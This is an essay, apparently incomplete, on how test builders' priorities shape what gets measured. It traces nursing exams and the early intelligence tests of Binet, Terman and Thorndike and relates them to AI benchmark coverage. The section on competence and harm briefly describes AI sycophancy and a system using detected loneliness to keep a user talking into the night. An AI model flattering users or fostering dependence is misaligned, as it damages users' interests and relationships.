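# How developer values shape which AI capabilities get measured and made safe

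## How the choices of test builders enter a measurement

An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a common kind of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare systems. Developers run benchmarks while they build a model and publish the scores when they release it. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

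A benchmark's builders decide which ability it stands for, which questions it includes and what counts as a right answer. The psychologists who built the first intelligence tests, more than a century ago, made the same decisions. One criticism of AI testing is that test builders measure what they prize, such as programming and mathematics, and neglect the skills people use to deal with and care for one another. On this view the neglect is also a safety problem, because nobody looks for the damage a system can do through its relationships with users. This criticism is a hypothesis, and checking it requires some vocabulary from the study of measurement.

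### A test for good nurses

If a hospital wants a test that picks out good nurses, whoever builds the test has to choose what to measure, which questions to ask, what to check the scores against, and how to use them.

The test should measure a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". "Good nurse" could mean someone who never gets a dose wrong, someone who keeps calm in an emergency, or someone who sees that a silent patient is frightened. Asking the profession does not settle which meaning to test. *A scoping review of admission criteria and selection methods in nursing education* summarises a 2017 thesis in which nurse educators wanted applicants with compassion, empathy, passion, intelligence and an innate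 desire to help. A test of all these qualities would measure several constructs at once.

Then the builder picks the items, the single questions or tasks, as Lewis Terman did when he revised the first French intelligence scale for American children in 1916. For the NCLEX-RN, the licensing exam for registered nurses in the United States, *2026 NCLEX-RN® and 2026 NCLEX-PN® Test Plans* (Tillman, 2025) gives 13 to 19 per cent of the items to drugs and intravenous treatment and 6 to 12 per cent to "psychosocial integrity", roughly the patient's mental and social wellbeing. In the parallel exam for practical nurses, a more junior grade, the ranges are 10 to 16 and 9 to 15 per cent, so the two areas get almost equal weight. The committee that Tillman chairs bases the plans on studies of what new nurses do at work, the judgment of expert panels and comments from regulators. The weights are still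 a decision, but the reasons for them are published, and the exam's owners revise the plans every three years, according to the *Test Plans*.

To find out whether the test works, the builder needs a criterion, an outside standard to check the scores against. Two British studies in the same scoping review used different criteria for the multiple mini interview, in which applicants move through a series of short interviews at separate stations. One, from 2016, followed 204 students and found that interview scores predicted their academic marks. The other, by Callwood and colleagues in 2017, followed 227 student nurses, midwives and paramedics and found that a seven-station version predicted how they did in practice at the end of their first year. A hospital that chooses questions to predict marks may end up with different questions, and different nurses, from one that chooses them to predict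 conduct on the ward.

In *Creating Caring Institutions*, the political theorist Tronto (2010) doubts that patients' own ratings solve this problem, because satisfying a customer may not be the same as caring for someone adequately, and people in need of care often lack the information and independence that customers are assumed to have. She adds that nursing satisfaction surveys accept answers only from the patient, although a relative may have seen as much or more.

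The last choice test builders make is what the score will be used for. A licensing exam for nurses has to identify who is safe to start work. It tells a hospital little about which licensed applicant to hire, since all of them passed, and it tells a ward manager even less about which nurses need training in difficult conversations. Evidence that a score works for one of these purposes does not show that it works for the others.

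### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn, which tells people who solve its puzzle games quickly that they are smarter than 95 per cent of chief executives. Speed at sudoku is real and easy to time, but it is a poor test of intelligence.

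A test can fail by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure or by measuring something else as well. A written exam on comforting the bereaved does both, because candidates never face a grieving person and fast readers have an advantage.

When a fully adequate criterion exists, investigators can validate a test by correlating its scores with that criterion. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with the many cases where none exists. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation fits both a test of proneness to anxiety and a test of academic ambition, so the investigator gathers more evidence. The scores correlate 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern would be expected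 if the test measured anxiety, but not if it measured ambition. Validity in this sense rests on a body of evidence, including evidence that the test is unrelated to things it should be unrelated to, and a later finding can undermine it.

People can come to trust a test more than the criterion first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions, and would otherwise have discarded it. Within decades, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained of his stupidity, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl regard this as legitimate progress, like coming to trust a thermometer over the feel of a hand. But once people treat a test as the authority, they can lose sight of the judgments its builder started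 from.

AI researchers have adopted the concept from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models, the systems behind chatbots, as constructs. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that score higher on one should tend to score higher on the others.

Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles reviewed, 78 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but close to half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity. In 12 per cent, the builders took their items solely from data that was easy to obtain. Exact matching, which gives credit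 only when an answer is identical to a stored one, was used at least partly in 81 per cent. It suits arithmetic but not a reply to someone whose father has just died. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, so small differences between these figures mean little.

### Coverage and benchmark effort

People who complain that tests neglect a skill may mean that no item measures it, or that very few do. Coverage is the share of entries on a defined list of skills, jobs or harms that at least one test item measures. Benchmark effort is the share of all test items devoted to one entry on the list. Here are two invented nursing tests of 100 items each.

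| Skill | Items in test A | Items in test B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating drug doses | 20 | 60 |
| Preventing infection | 20 | 35 |
| Monitoring vital signs | 20 | 3 |
| Explaining treatment to patients | 20 | 1 |
| Comforting frightened patients | 20 | 1 |

Both tests have full coverage. A candidate who misses every item on explaining and comforting but gets the rest right scores 60 on test A and 98 on test B. Anyone who reads only the total from test B will think that candidate is an excellent nurse.

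The two terms come from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out work step by step on a computer) to a United States government catalogue of occupations and work activities. Together, the benchmarks involved 85.4 per cent of the skills in the catalogue, but effort was heavily concentrated on two of them, getting information and working with computers.

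Uneven effort can be justified. A builder might defend test B on the ground that a wrong dose can kill. Calling a skill neglected requires comparing the effort spent on it with some measure of its importance, and choosing that measure is also a value judgment. Wang and colleagues compare effort with employment, weighting each occupation by the skill's importance to it, and also with pay. A hospital lawyer would weight the list by the cost of mistakes, and patients might weight it by what they remember of their stay.

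### Three kinds of developer values

"Developer values" here means the priorities of those who build or choose tests. The phrase covers at least three different things.

Some of test builders' choices reflect their moral beliefs. Eriksson and colleagues list a preference for "efficiency at the expense of care" among the assumptions that researchers have found in benchmark culture. They also cite work arguing that longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight, increasingly informs AI safety research and its benchmark competitions.

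Commercial and institutional priorities also influence test builders, who can follow them without sharing them. According to the same review, many benchmarks come from industry and focus on tasks with a high economic reward, and companies use the scores to attract customers and investors.

The remaining kind is a scientific preference for what can be scored cleanly. A program can check code by running it, but it can't check an apology that way. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern they found to "methodological convenience". They point to management, which gets very little benchmark effort even though it is well paid and done largely on computers. If builders chose what to test only by how well the work pays, they would have tested management heavily. Personal care and service work, which is badly paid, also gets little effort, but that fits either explanation. Wang and colleagues inferred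 this motive from the pattern and did not ask the builders for their reasons.

In general, readers can't tell from a test alone why its builder left something out. Suppose a hospital's test for nurses has no item on comforting patients. The test would be the same whether the builder thought comfort unimportant, judged failures of comfort less dangerous than failures of dosage, or left the matter to a later interview. It would also be the same if the hospital had refused to pay for actors and trained observers, or if the builder thought comfort the most important thing a nurse does but dropped it because two examiners could never agree on a mark.

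Telling whether a gap in testing reflects the difficulty of scoring or the builders' priorities requires evidence from outside the test, such as builders' stated reasons, their budgets, or what happens when conditions change. If difficulty of scoring is the cause, the gap ought to narrow once conversation becomes easy to score. Language models that grade other models' answers may make it easier, and Bean and colleagues found them in 17 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed. If the gap stayed open after reliable grading became easy, that would point towards priorities instead.

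### Social, relational and care competence

Social competence and relational competence are also different skills. Social competence is skill in understanding other people and acting well among them. Relational competence is skill in conducting a relationship over time, including handling disagreement, setting limits and making up after conflict, so a person can be charming at a dinner but bad at maintaining a long friendship.

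The definition of care competence here follows Tronto, who with Berenice Fisher defined care broadly as everything people do "to maintain, continue, and repair" their world so as to live in it as well as possible. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) divides care into four phases and ties a quality to each. Caring about means noticing a need, which takes attentiveness. Caring for means accepting responsibility for seeing that the need is met. Caregiving is the actual work, and it takes competence. A nurse who has to monitor blood pressure, for example, must know how to do it. Care-receiving is the response of the person cared for, and it calls for responsiveness, the habit of checking whether the help worked. Often the check reveals a new need and the process starts over.

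When a patient stops eating, one nurse might only record it. Another might notice the problem, take responsibility for it, find that his dentures hurt, get them adjusted, and come back at supper to see whether he eats. An exam question on the case would probably state that the patient is not eating because of ill-fitting dentures and ask what the nurse should do. It would test only the third phase, providing the care, because the need and the nurse's responsibility are given and the question ends before supper. The same is true of most single-question tests of an AI system. A test of all four phases would have to leave the need unstated and continue long enough to show whether the help worked.

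Tronto also warns of paternalism, in which carers assume they know what another person needs better than that person does. So a system that intervened at every sign of distress would not be showing a high degree of care competence.

### Competence and harm

A missing competence differs from a harm. Confidence tricksters, for example, read people very well and use that skill to do harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* by comparing two OpenAI language models. They argue that GPT-5 surpasses GPT-2 in knowledge and coherence and may be less safe for that reason, because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 could not.

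Social skill works the same way. A system that detects loneliness accurately can use what it detects to encourage a user to ring a friend, or to keep the user talking to it until three in the morning. The second is a relational harm, meaning damage to a person's relationships, or to their capacity for them, caused by interaction with an AI system. A system that accurately senses what users would like to hear can also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for this fault in April 2025. A high score on an empathy test is therefore no evidence of safety. A clean record on harms does not show competence either, since a system that declined every personal conversation would do no damage there and give no help.

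### The argument in four links

With these terms in place, the criticism of AI testing becomes a chain of four claims:

1. Builders' priorities decide what gets tested.
2. What gets tested attracts effort, so that developers improve it.
3. Builders test social and care competences less than other abilities.
4. Harms in that area therefore go unnoticed until they reach users.

Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, since any of them may fail to hold. The claim about priorities needs evidence of builders' reasons, because the gap looks the same whatever produced it. The claim about effort is a widely shared opinion. Bean and colleagues and Eriksson and colleagues both write that benchmarks steer research, but the influence may also run the other way, with builders writing tests for whatever models have just begun to do well. An untested skill may improve anyway as a by-product of general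 training.

Counting tests against a stated list of competences and a stated standard of comparison can show whether builders test social and care competences less. The link between missing tests and harm is the hardest to establish, because it requires cases in which a harm occurred, the developer had no test for it, and a feasible test would have caught it in time. Cases in which the developer had the test, saw the result and released the system anyway would count against this explanation, because the failure was in the decision to release and better test coverage would not have prevented it.

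## What the first intelligence tests rewarded, and how their items were chosen

The psychologists who built the first intelligence tests wrote books and articles explaining, often at length, why they kept some questions and threw out others. These writings are good evidence on the argument's first step, that builders' priorities decide what gets tested. They also contain a rule for choosing items, which could keep a skill out of a test even if nobody thought the skill unimportant.

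### A test for the schools of Paris

In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the schooling of what officials then called defective children. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), the English translation of papers from 1905 to 1911, reports the commission's main decision that schools could not move a child to a special class until an examination had shown that the state of his intelligence kept him from benefiting to an average degree from ordinary teaching. The commission did not say how to examine the child, so Alfred Binet, a psychologist, and Théodore Simon, a physician, set out to supply a method.

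Binet and Simon wanted to replace the impressions of doctors, who disagreed badly. A colleague had told them of one child who was described in four medical certificates as, in turn, an imbecile, an idiot, feeble-minded and a degenerate. They also suspected that a doctor who ran an institution might unconsciously rate children low on admission and high on discharge, which would make his methods look effective. These errors could hurt children, because membership of a special class could, they wrote, "never be a mark of distinction", and schools should spare anyone who did not belong there.

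School performance became the criterion for the test because the commission needed it to pick out children who could not keep up in ordinary schools. The commission had not asked which children could comfort a friend or look after a younger brother, so Binet and Simon had no reason to check test scores against those abilities.

However, they did not want an exam in school subjects. In a 1905 passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Binet's Intelligence Test*, Binet sets out to measure natural intelligence. He says its fundamental faculty is judgment, which he equates with good sense, initiative and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". Francis Galton, who first tried to measure intelligence in the late nineteenth century, had instead taken sharp senses as the sign of it, as Minton (1998) explains in his introduction to the 1905 paper.

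Binet and Simon published 30 tasks in 1905 and a scale arranged by age in 1908. *The Measurement of Intelligence* (Terman, 1916) describes how Binet chose and arranged the tasks. Binet tried them on about 200 children aged 3 to 15. If two thirds to three quarters of the seven-year-olds passed a task, he made it a seven-year task, and a child who got as far as a typical seven-year-old had a "mental age" of seven. He kept a task only if older children passed it much more often than younger ones and if, among children of the same age, those already known to be bright passed it more often than those known to be dull.

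*Variable Factors in the Binet Tests* (Brigham, 1917), a Princeton doctoral study, reports that Binet and Simon dropped many of the tasks closest to schoolwork in 1911. It also repeats Binet's story about a boy of ten and a half who looked dull, did not know the date and read syllable by syllable. When Binet asked him why we judge people by their acts rather than their words, the boy answered that words are not very sure and acts are more sure. Binet gave this answer more weight than the poor reading and decided that the boy was not as backward as he seemed.

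### Terman's 1,000 children

The American version that Lewis Terman and his students made at Stanford University became known as the Stanford-Binet. Time magazine reported in March 1937 that examiners had used it to score some 250,000 people the year before, including schoolchildren and inmates of institutions for young offenders.

Terman revised Binet's scale because it was too easy for younger children and too hard for older ones. An average child of 5 tested at nearly 6, and an average child of 12 at about 11. To correct this, his team picked schools in communities of average social standing and tested every pupil who was within two months of a birthday. They then excluded foreign-born children from the results, which left about 1,000 children, 905 of them between 5 and 14.

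Terman expressed each result as an intelligence quotient, or IQ, which is mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. A child of 10 with a mental age of 12 has an IQ of 120. He required the median child at every age to have an IQ of about 100. The first arrangement of items did not give that result, so he moved items to a higher or lower age group or changed the standard for passing them, and then rescored all the children. He needed three rounds of revision.

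Terman built the scale so that the median score would be 100 for children born in the United States. The finished test therefore compared immigrant children with a standard based only on US-born children.

Fitting a scale to age in this way does not determine what it measures. Brigham points out that someone could follow the same procedure with measurements such as height, weight and grip strength, and get a physical age for every child instead of a mental age. Terman needed another rule to decide whether an item measured intelligence.

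### The rule for keeping an item

Terman called each item a "test" and judged its validity in four steps:

1. Give the children the scale and work out each child's IQ.
2. Divide the children of each age into those with an IQ below 90, those from 90 to 109, and those at 110 or above.
3. For each item near that age level, find the percentage of each group that passed.
4. Keep the item if the top group passed it decidedly more often than the bottom group. Otherwise treat it as unsatisfactory.

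This example uses invented numbers to show how ten-year-olds might do on two test items. In the first, the examiner asks the child what a word means, and in the second, the examiner watches the child try to settle a quarrel between two classmates.

| Item | Passed, IQ below 90 | Passed, IQ 90 to 109 | Passed, IQ 110 and above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a word | 30% | 60% | 90% | Keep |
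| Settling a quarrel | 58% | 60% | 59% | Drop |

Children with high IQs did no better on the quarrel item than children with low IQs, so Terman would have had to drop it even if it was an excellent measure of how well children settle quarrels. He would have had to do so even if he thought peacemaking was the most valuable skill a child can have.

Suppose another builder starts with 50 items on quarrels, apologies and comforting. She arranges them by age, calculates a "social quotient" for each child and uses it to divide the same children into three groups. In this invented population, skill with words and skill with quarrels are unrelated. Perhaps 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the children in the low, middle and high groups now pass the quarrel item, so she keeps it. About 60 per cent of every group pass the vocabulary item, so she drops it. Both builders applied the same rule honestly, but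 they ended up with different tests because they started from different items.

The reversal depends on the two skills being nearly unrelated. If children who knew more words also settled quarrels better, Terman's rule would have let him keep the quarrel item. Only research on real children can show whether the skills are related, and psychologists took up that question after Edward Thorndike named "social intelligence" as a separate ability in 1920.

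Terman started with Binet's scale and dropped only 3 of its 54 items. He also tried out about 40 new items, each of which had to agree with a scale that began as a way to find children who could not cope at school. *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, an earlier journal report of the same work by Terman, Lyman and colleagues, states that an item meeting this rule "must be accepted as valid or the entire scale must be rejected".

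The rule had the advantage of keeping personal taste out of the choice of items. Terman found that some items critics had attacked, such as counting thirteen pennies and naming the days of the week, agreed closely with the rest of the scale. He discarded other items that psychologists had praised because they did not agree with it closely.

Terman dropped three of Binet's items: repeating two digits, a puzzle about a reversed triangle, and "resisting suggestion." Brigham's list shows that the last of these concerned the length of lines, not standing up to other people, as the name might suggest. Terman dropped it because it correlated so little with intelligence, by which he meant the scale as a whole. Binet had placed it among the items for twelve-year-olds and counted self-criticism among the marks of intelligence. A test designer who gave independent judgment more weight could have read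 the low correlation as a fault in the scale.

### Questions about other people

Terman wrote that he did not claim to test the emotions or the will with the scale, beyond what came out naturally in the other answers. He told examiners to read the score alongside a child's health, home, play habits, and social and moral traits.

Even so, he kept several questions about dealing with people. At the eight-year level, the examiner asks what to do "if a playmate hits you without meaning to do it". To pass, the child has to excuse or overlook the blow. "I would ask him why he did it" and "Tell them not to do it again" both fail. The examiner also asks what to do after breaking something that belongs to someone else. Children pass if they offer to pay or apologise, but not if they only own up, and such answers made up more than a fifth of the failures.

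This scoring reflects a view of good behaviour. Terman could defend it, since the child hears in the first question that the blow was an accident, and a child who asks why may not have listened. But another test builder might have given credit to the child who wanted to talk it over. The questions also test only what a child says, so a boy who hits back every day in the playground passes if he knows he is supposed to let it go.

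At the twelve-year level, the child has to define three of the words pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice. Terman also tried goodness and kindness, but said he dropped them because they produced too many doubtful definitions. Even intelligent children gave circular answers like "Kindness means to be kind to some one." Such answers were less than half as common with pity, revenge and envy. This is a small example of a test builder removing words to do with care because the answers were hard to mark, since he kept similar words, and a child's ability to define pity does not show that the child feels it.

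Answers earned no credit for moral sentiment alone. In one fable, a driver whose cart is stuck calls on Hercules for help instead of pushing. "God helps those who help themselves" earned full marks as the lesson, and "To help those who are in trouble" earned none. This is a fair test of understanding, because the fable does teach self-reliance.

Terman thought that Binet had put "rather excessive emphasis on abstract reasoning" and on language. One of his remedies was a puzzle in which the child draws the path he would walk to find a ball lost in a round field. This extended the scale to practical planning, but not to getting on with people. But he also added a vocabulary test, which he considered probably worth more than any three other items. For most subjects, this test alone gave an IQ within 10 per cent of the full-scale result.

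He also had a theoretical reason not to want a separate test of social skill. He believed that moral, social and business judgment were all functions of intelligence, so a good measure of intelligence would cover them. But he also thought good conduct required self-restraint, which his scale did not measure directly, and he accepted that many intelligent criminals lacked it.

To learn how children got on with others, Terman collected information, mostly from teachers, on 31 children whose mental age was 25 per cent above their actual age. Of these, 25 were described as socially adaptable and 2 as not, with 4 doubtful. He used these answers to argue against the belief that clever children are odd or unpopular. He cared about social adjustment, but he judged it from untested impressions, and in the same book he argued that such impressions were a poor guide to intelligence.

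### Boys and girls, rich and poor

Terman's own account of the 1916 Stanford-Binet does not support the common story that he adjusted the items until boys and girls scored equally. He compared 457 boys with 448 girls and found that the girls scored higher through age 13, by 2 or 3 points at most ages, but lower at 14. He thought the girls were probably still ahead at 14, because more girls than boys of that age had already moved up to high school, where his team did not test. He called the difference too small to matter in practice and rejected a suggestion by the psychologists Yerkes and Bridges that the sexes might need separate norms.

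Terman also compared the sexes item by item. Boys did decidedly better at arithmetical reasoning, making change and solving a form board, a kind of puzzle. Girls did better at finding rhymes, tying a bow, drawing designs from memory and answering the "comprehension questions", which include the ones about the playmate and the broken property. Terman lists these differences but doesn't say that he moved or removed any item because of them. He says he chose items for their fit with age, their agreement with the scale and, for a few words, how easy they were to mark.

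If the story is true of any Stanford scale, it must be true of the 1937 revision, which Terman made with his former student Maud Merrill. The Science Museum Group, which holds a set of the materials, says they intended its two forms, L and M, to be more reliable, more objective and better standardised than the 1916 test. According to a review of *Measuring Intelligence*, the book that introduced the revision, they spent ten years on it and used a much larger sample. None of these aims requires the sexes to have equal averages, and the 1916 figures are not evidence of how Terman and Merrill treated sex differences two decades later.

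Test builders sometimes dropped items that favored one sex. Between the wars, the builders of a Scottish test rejected a cube-counting task partly because boys did much better at it than girls. Builders could also choose items that showed differences, as Terman and Catharine Cox Miles did in 1936 when they published a questionnaire on masculinity and femininity made up of traits that separated the sexes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Terman, Lewis (1877–1956)*. The choice of items can therefore determine whether the same boys and girls look alike or different on a test.

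The gap between social classes was much larger. Teachers sorted about half of the children Terman tested by social status, and the median IQ was 107 in the group they called superior and 93 in the group they called inferior. Terman left this gap in the scale as well and concluded that it came mostly from inborn ability. Part of his evidence was the correlation between IQ and social status, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.43 among the younger children and 0.29 among the oldest. He argued that if good homes produced high scores, the correlation should have grown stronger the longer children lived in them.

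The argument has some force, but the older children had also spent more years at school, which could have made up for some of the differences between their homes. Terman cited teachers' ratings of intelligence and schoolwork too, though a comfortable home can raise those as well as test scores. He also tested 20 children from poor homes who had lived for some years in a well-run orphanage with a good village school, and all but three scored below average. But an orphanage is a doubtful substitute for a prosperous family, and it could not undo whatever had happened before the children arrived. Terman acknowledged that nobody had yet carried out, on a large scale, the crucial experiment of placing very young poor children in the best available surroundings and following them.

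He had much less evidence for his claims about race. After describing two Portuguese brothers with IQs in the high 70s, he asserted that this level was "very, very common" among Mexican, Native American and Black families, and that their dullness seemed to be racial. He gave no scores from a representative sample of any of these groups. He called for experiments but predicted that they would show enormous differences that no education could remove. He still held a similar view in 1932, when he wrote that the environment would never fully explain the difference in scores between Black and white Americans. A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) quotes the statement.

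Terman trusted the scale when comparing both the sexes and social classes. Since girls scored as well as boys, he attributed the scarcity of eminent women to closed professions, the work of raising children and the way girls were brought up, though he added that women's emotional traits might play a part. He looked to heredity to explain why poor children scored lower than rich ones.

Terman's rule could not have detected whether the items favoured children from certain homes. If every item gives well-off children the same advantage, every item agrees with the total score, and the rule keeps them all.

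### What Terman wanted the scores for

Binet and Simon had wanted to protect children from wrong placement. Terman shared that aim, but he also wanted to use intelligence tests for eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who had children. He predicted that the tests would soon bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives", people who passed as normal in daily life, "under the surveillance and protection of society". He expected this to reduce what he called the reproduction of feeble-mindedness, and with it crime and poverty. He wrote that nobody could yet persuade society to bar children who scored in the 70s from becoming parents, although he thought the group's high birth rate was a grave eugenic problem.

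He also expected research to establish the minimum IQ for each leading occupation, and he thought a large department store could save several times a psychologist's salary by employing one to screen out unfit applicants with the tests.

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, a committee of psychologists led by Robert Yerkes, with Terman as a member, wrote tests for the army that a roomful of men could take at once. Army Alpha was for recruits who could read English, and Army Beta used pictures and diagrams for those who could not. More than 1.7 million men were tested, and the army used the results to help decide whom to reject, whom to assign to simple labour and whom to consider as officers. With so many men to test, the examiners needed questions that clerks could mark quickly, which left little room for observing how a man treated the others in his unit.

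These purposes explain why Terman wanted to rank everyone by a single number. They do not show that he chose items to make poor people look unintelligent, and one of his corrections had the opposite effect. He found that earlier versions of the scale had too few items at the upper levels and so greatly exaggerated the number of feeble-minded adults. Of 104 adults whom he placed just above the usual limit for feeble-mindedness, half had fallen below it on the version by Henry Goddard, who had introduced Binet's scale to the United States. Terman would have had no reason to correct this if he had cared only about finding more people to put under surveillance.

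### How well the scores matched schoolwork

The best defence of the early tests is that they did what the schools needed. IQ correlated 0.45 with teachers' ratings of a child's schoolwork and 0.48 with their estimates of the child's intelligence. At a correlation of 0.45, differences in IQ account for about a fifth of the differences in schoolwork, so health, effort and good teaching could still matter a great deal.

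The link between IQ and schoolwork was clearer at the extremes. Terman found no child with an IQ between 70 and 79 who did satisfactory work in the grade for his age, and children with IQs of 120 or above were almost never behind. Scores were also fairly stable. When his team retested 18 children after two to four years and adjusted the first results to fit the revised scale, no IQ had changed by more than 8 points.

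Teachers' impressions, the usual alternative to tests, were also seriously flawed. Binet once asked three teachers to judge the intelligence of the same five children by any method they liked, and their estimates hardly agreed. One teacher gave two children different marks for the same answer because she had already decided that one was cleverer. A test could help children whose ability adults had missed. Terman describes a boy of seven and a half who tested above the twelve-year level, although neither his teacher nor his parents had noticed anything remarkable about him.

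About one child in ten had an IQ that differed seriously from the teacher's rating. Terman examined these cases and concluded that the teachers were wrong because they had compared each child with his classmates and forgotten his age. A boy held back two years could therefore pass as average among younger children. This explanation is plausible and could be checked against the children's ages. But Terman also treated the disagreements as further proof that the test was valid. By 1916 he was using the scale to correct teachers, whose opinions had first supported it.

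He had some evidence from outside the classroom. Businessmen with almost no schooling scored as well as pupils in the last two years of high school, so the test measured more than time spent in lessons. Of 150 homeless unemployed men, at least 15 per cent scored in the range he called feeble-minded, which he estimated was ten or fifteen times the rate in the general population. He also cited surveys of prisons and reformatories that reported high rates of low intelligence, but some of these used the older scales, which he criticised for overstating such rates among adults.

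Other educators noticed how much schools had shaped the field. Hines (1923), in *Measuring Intelligence*, listed leading psychologists' recent definitions of intelligence, including Terman's, which equated it with the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Hines objected that the psychologists had set their criteria "too frequently within the shadow of school walls". He asked whether a farmer with eight years of schooling who raised the finest hogs in his state was less intelligent than his son, who had two degrees and a successful career as an administrator. Terman's evidence could not settle the question, because he had compared adults' scores with business, unemployment and crime but had no figures on how well people farmed, brought up their children or looked after the sick.

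## Why psychologists' tests of social intelligence and care stayed marginal

Three years before Hines, Edward Thorndike also complained that the tests stayed too close to school. In *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), he told magazine readers that people have several kinds of intelligence and that psychologists could measure only one of them well. Thorndike taught educational psychology at Teachers College in New York and built tests himself. His explanation helps show whether test builders left out social skill because they saw little value in it or because they could not score it.

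### Thorndike's three intelligences

Thorndike divided intelligence into three kinds for practical purposes. Mechanical intelligence is the ability to understand and manage things such as a lathe or a boat. Abstract intelligence is the same ability applied to words, numbers and scientific laws. Social intelligence is the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls" and to act wisely in human relations. He expected people to be fairly consistent within each kind but uneven across them, so the best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman.

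He printed four sample tests of abstract intelligence that a reader could finish in fifteen and a half minutes. One asked whether the two words in each of forty pairs meant the same or the opposite. For social intelligence, he only suggested showing a child photographs of women's faces and asking which lady was worried, or which one the child would ask for help. He doubted that this would work. He thought a proper test needed real people to respond to, time to adjust to them, and the use of face, voice and gesture. He wrote that social intelligence could be seen in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms, but that it "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory".

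So Thorndike thought the skill mattered and said there was no test for it because testing it was difficult. But mechanical tests also lagged, and they were not especially hard to mark. An examiner could hand someone the parts of a lock and see whether he put it together. Convenience probably mattered too, because mechanical tests need equipment, while an examiner can give a sheet of word pairs to a roomful of people.

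Thorndike also ranked the kinds of intelligence. In his contribution to the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, he defined intellect as the ability to respond well where truth or fact is the standard, and he called handling abstractions its more intellectual variety. This definition fits skill at arithmetic better than skill at consoling people, because two replies to a grieving friend can be equally true even if one is much kinder.

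Even a perfect test of social intelligence, as he defined it, would not have measured care. He said that a man who succeeds as a politician would probably also have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man.

### The George Washington test

Psychologists at George Washington University published the first widely used test of social intelligence in 1926. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social* lists its sections as including judgment in social situations, memory for names and faces, and observation of human behaviour. In some editions, people also had to name the state of mind behind a remark or a facial expression, and a later edition tested their sense of humour. People chose from printed answers, and a scorer counted how many matched a key. Anyone who recognised the tactful answer got the point, whether or not they would have acted tactfully themselves.

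The results attracted plenty of interest. Scientific American's *Are You Socially Intelligent?* analysed the scores of 7,000 people. In 1928 Thelma Hunt, one of the test's builders, reported that employees' scores correlated with their supervisors' ratings of how well they got along with others. But she also found that scores on the test had a correlation of 0.54 with scores on the university's test of mental alertness, an early intelligence test.

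A correlation of 0.54 means the two tests share about 29 per cent of their variation, so a separate social skill could still exist. Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, looked for one with factor analysis, a method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The social subtests mostly fell into the same group as the subtests of mental alertness. In a review published in 1937, he and Saul Stein concluded that the test depended so heavily on working with words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence obscured any differences in social intelligence. They recommended films and staged situations, which would be closer to real social behaviour and rely less on language.

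The test's builders cared enough about social skill to try to measure it. They put the test on paper to make it practical, but it mostly measured verbal ability.

### Why the research stopped

Psychologists went on using the test for decades anyway. In *History, Her Story*, Landy describes the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as "largely mindless", a search for anything that correlated with a popular but badly conceived test. By 1960, he writes, most of the leading specialists in mental measurement had dismissed the idea of social intelligence. One of them, David Wechsler, whose intelligence scales had by then become standard, held that it was just general intelligence applied to social situations.

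In 1955, Lee Cronbach showed that the usual scores in research on how accurately people judge one another mixed several things together. A judge who guessed that everyone was close to average could score better than one who noticed real differences between people but exaggerated them.

J. P. Guilford of the University of Southern California tried again in the 1960s with money from the Office of Naval Research. Maureen O'Sullivan, a junior researcher on the project, recalls in the same article that she and a colleague spent five years building 23 tests from photographs, sounds, cartoons and drawings. They gave these in a battery of 47 tests and found the five separate abilities that Guilford's theory predicted. Cronbach, who had been sceptical, accepted in 1970 that at least one of these abilities was clearly distinct. The team published six of the tests, and then the research almost disappeared.

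At a conference in 2005, Landy wondered aloud why "that woman" had abandoned such promising work. O'Sullivan, who was in the audience, told him that she had "a life to get on with". She later added that computers then could handle only 30 variables at a time, video was clumsy and expensive, and good reproductions of photographs cost a fortune. Psychologists were also more interested then in visible behaviour than in hidden abilities.

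This is one participant's memory of events more than thirty years earlier, but the technical obstacles were real, and they hindered exactly the sort of test Thorndike and Stein had asked for. The obstacles are only part of the explanation, though. The navy paid for the work, so at least one sponsor wanted it, and the early results were good. Yet hardly anyone else took it up, which suggests that other researchers did not think the question was worth the expense.

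### Who decides what a face expresses

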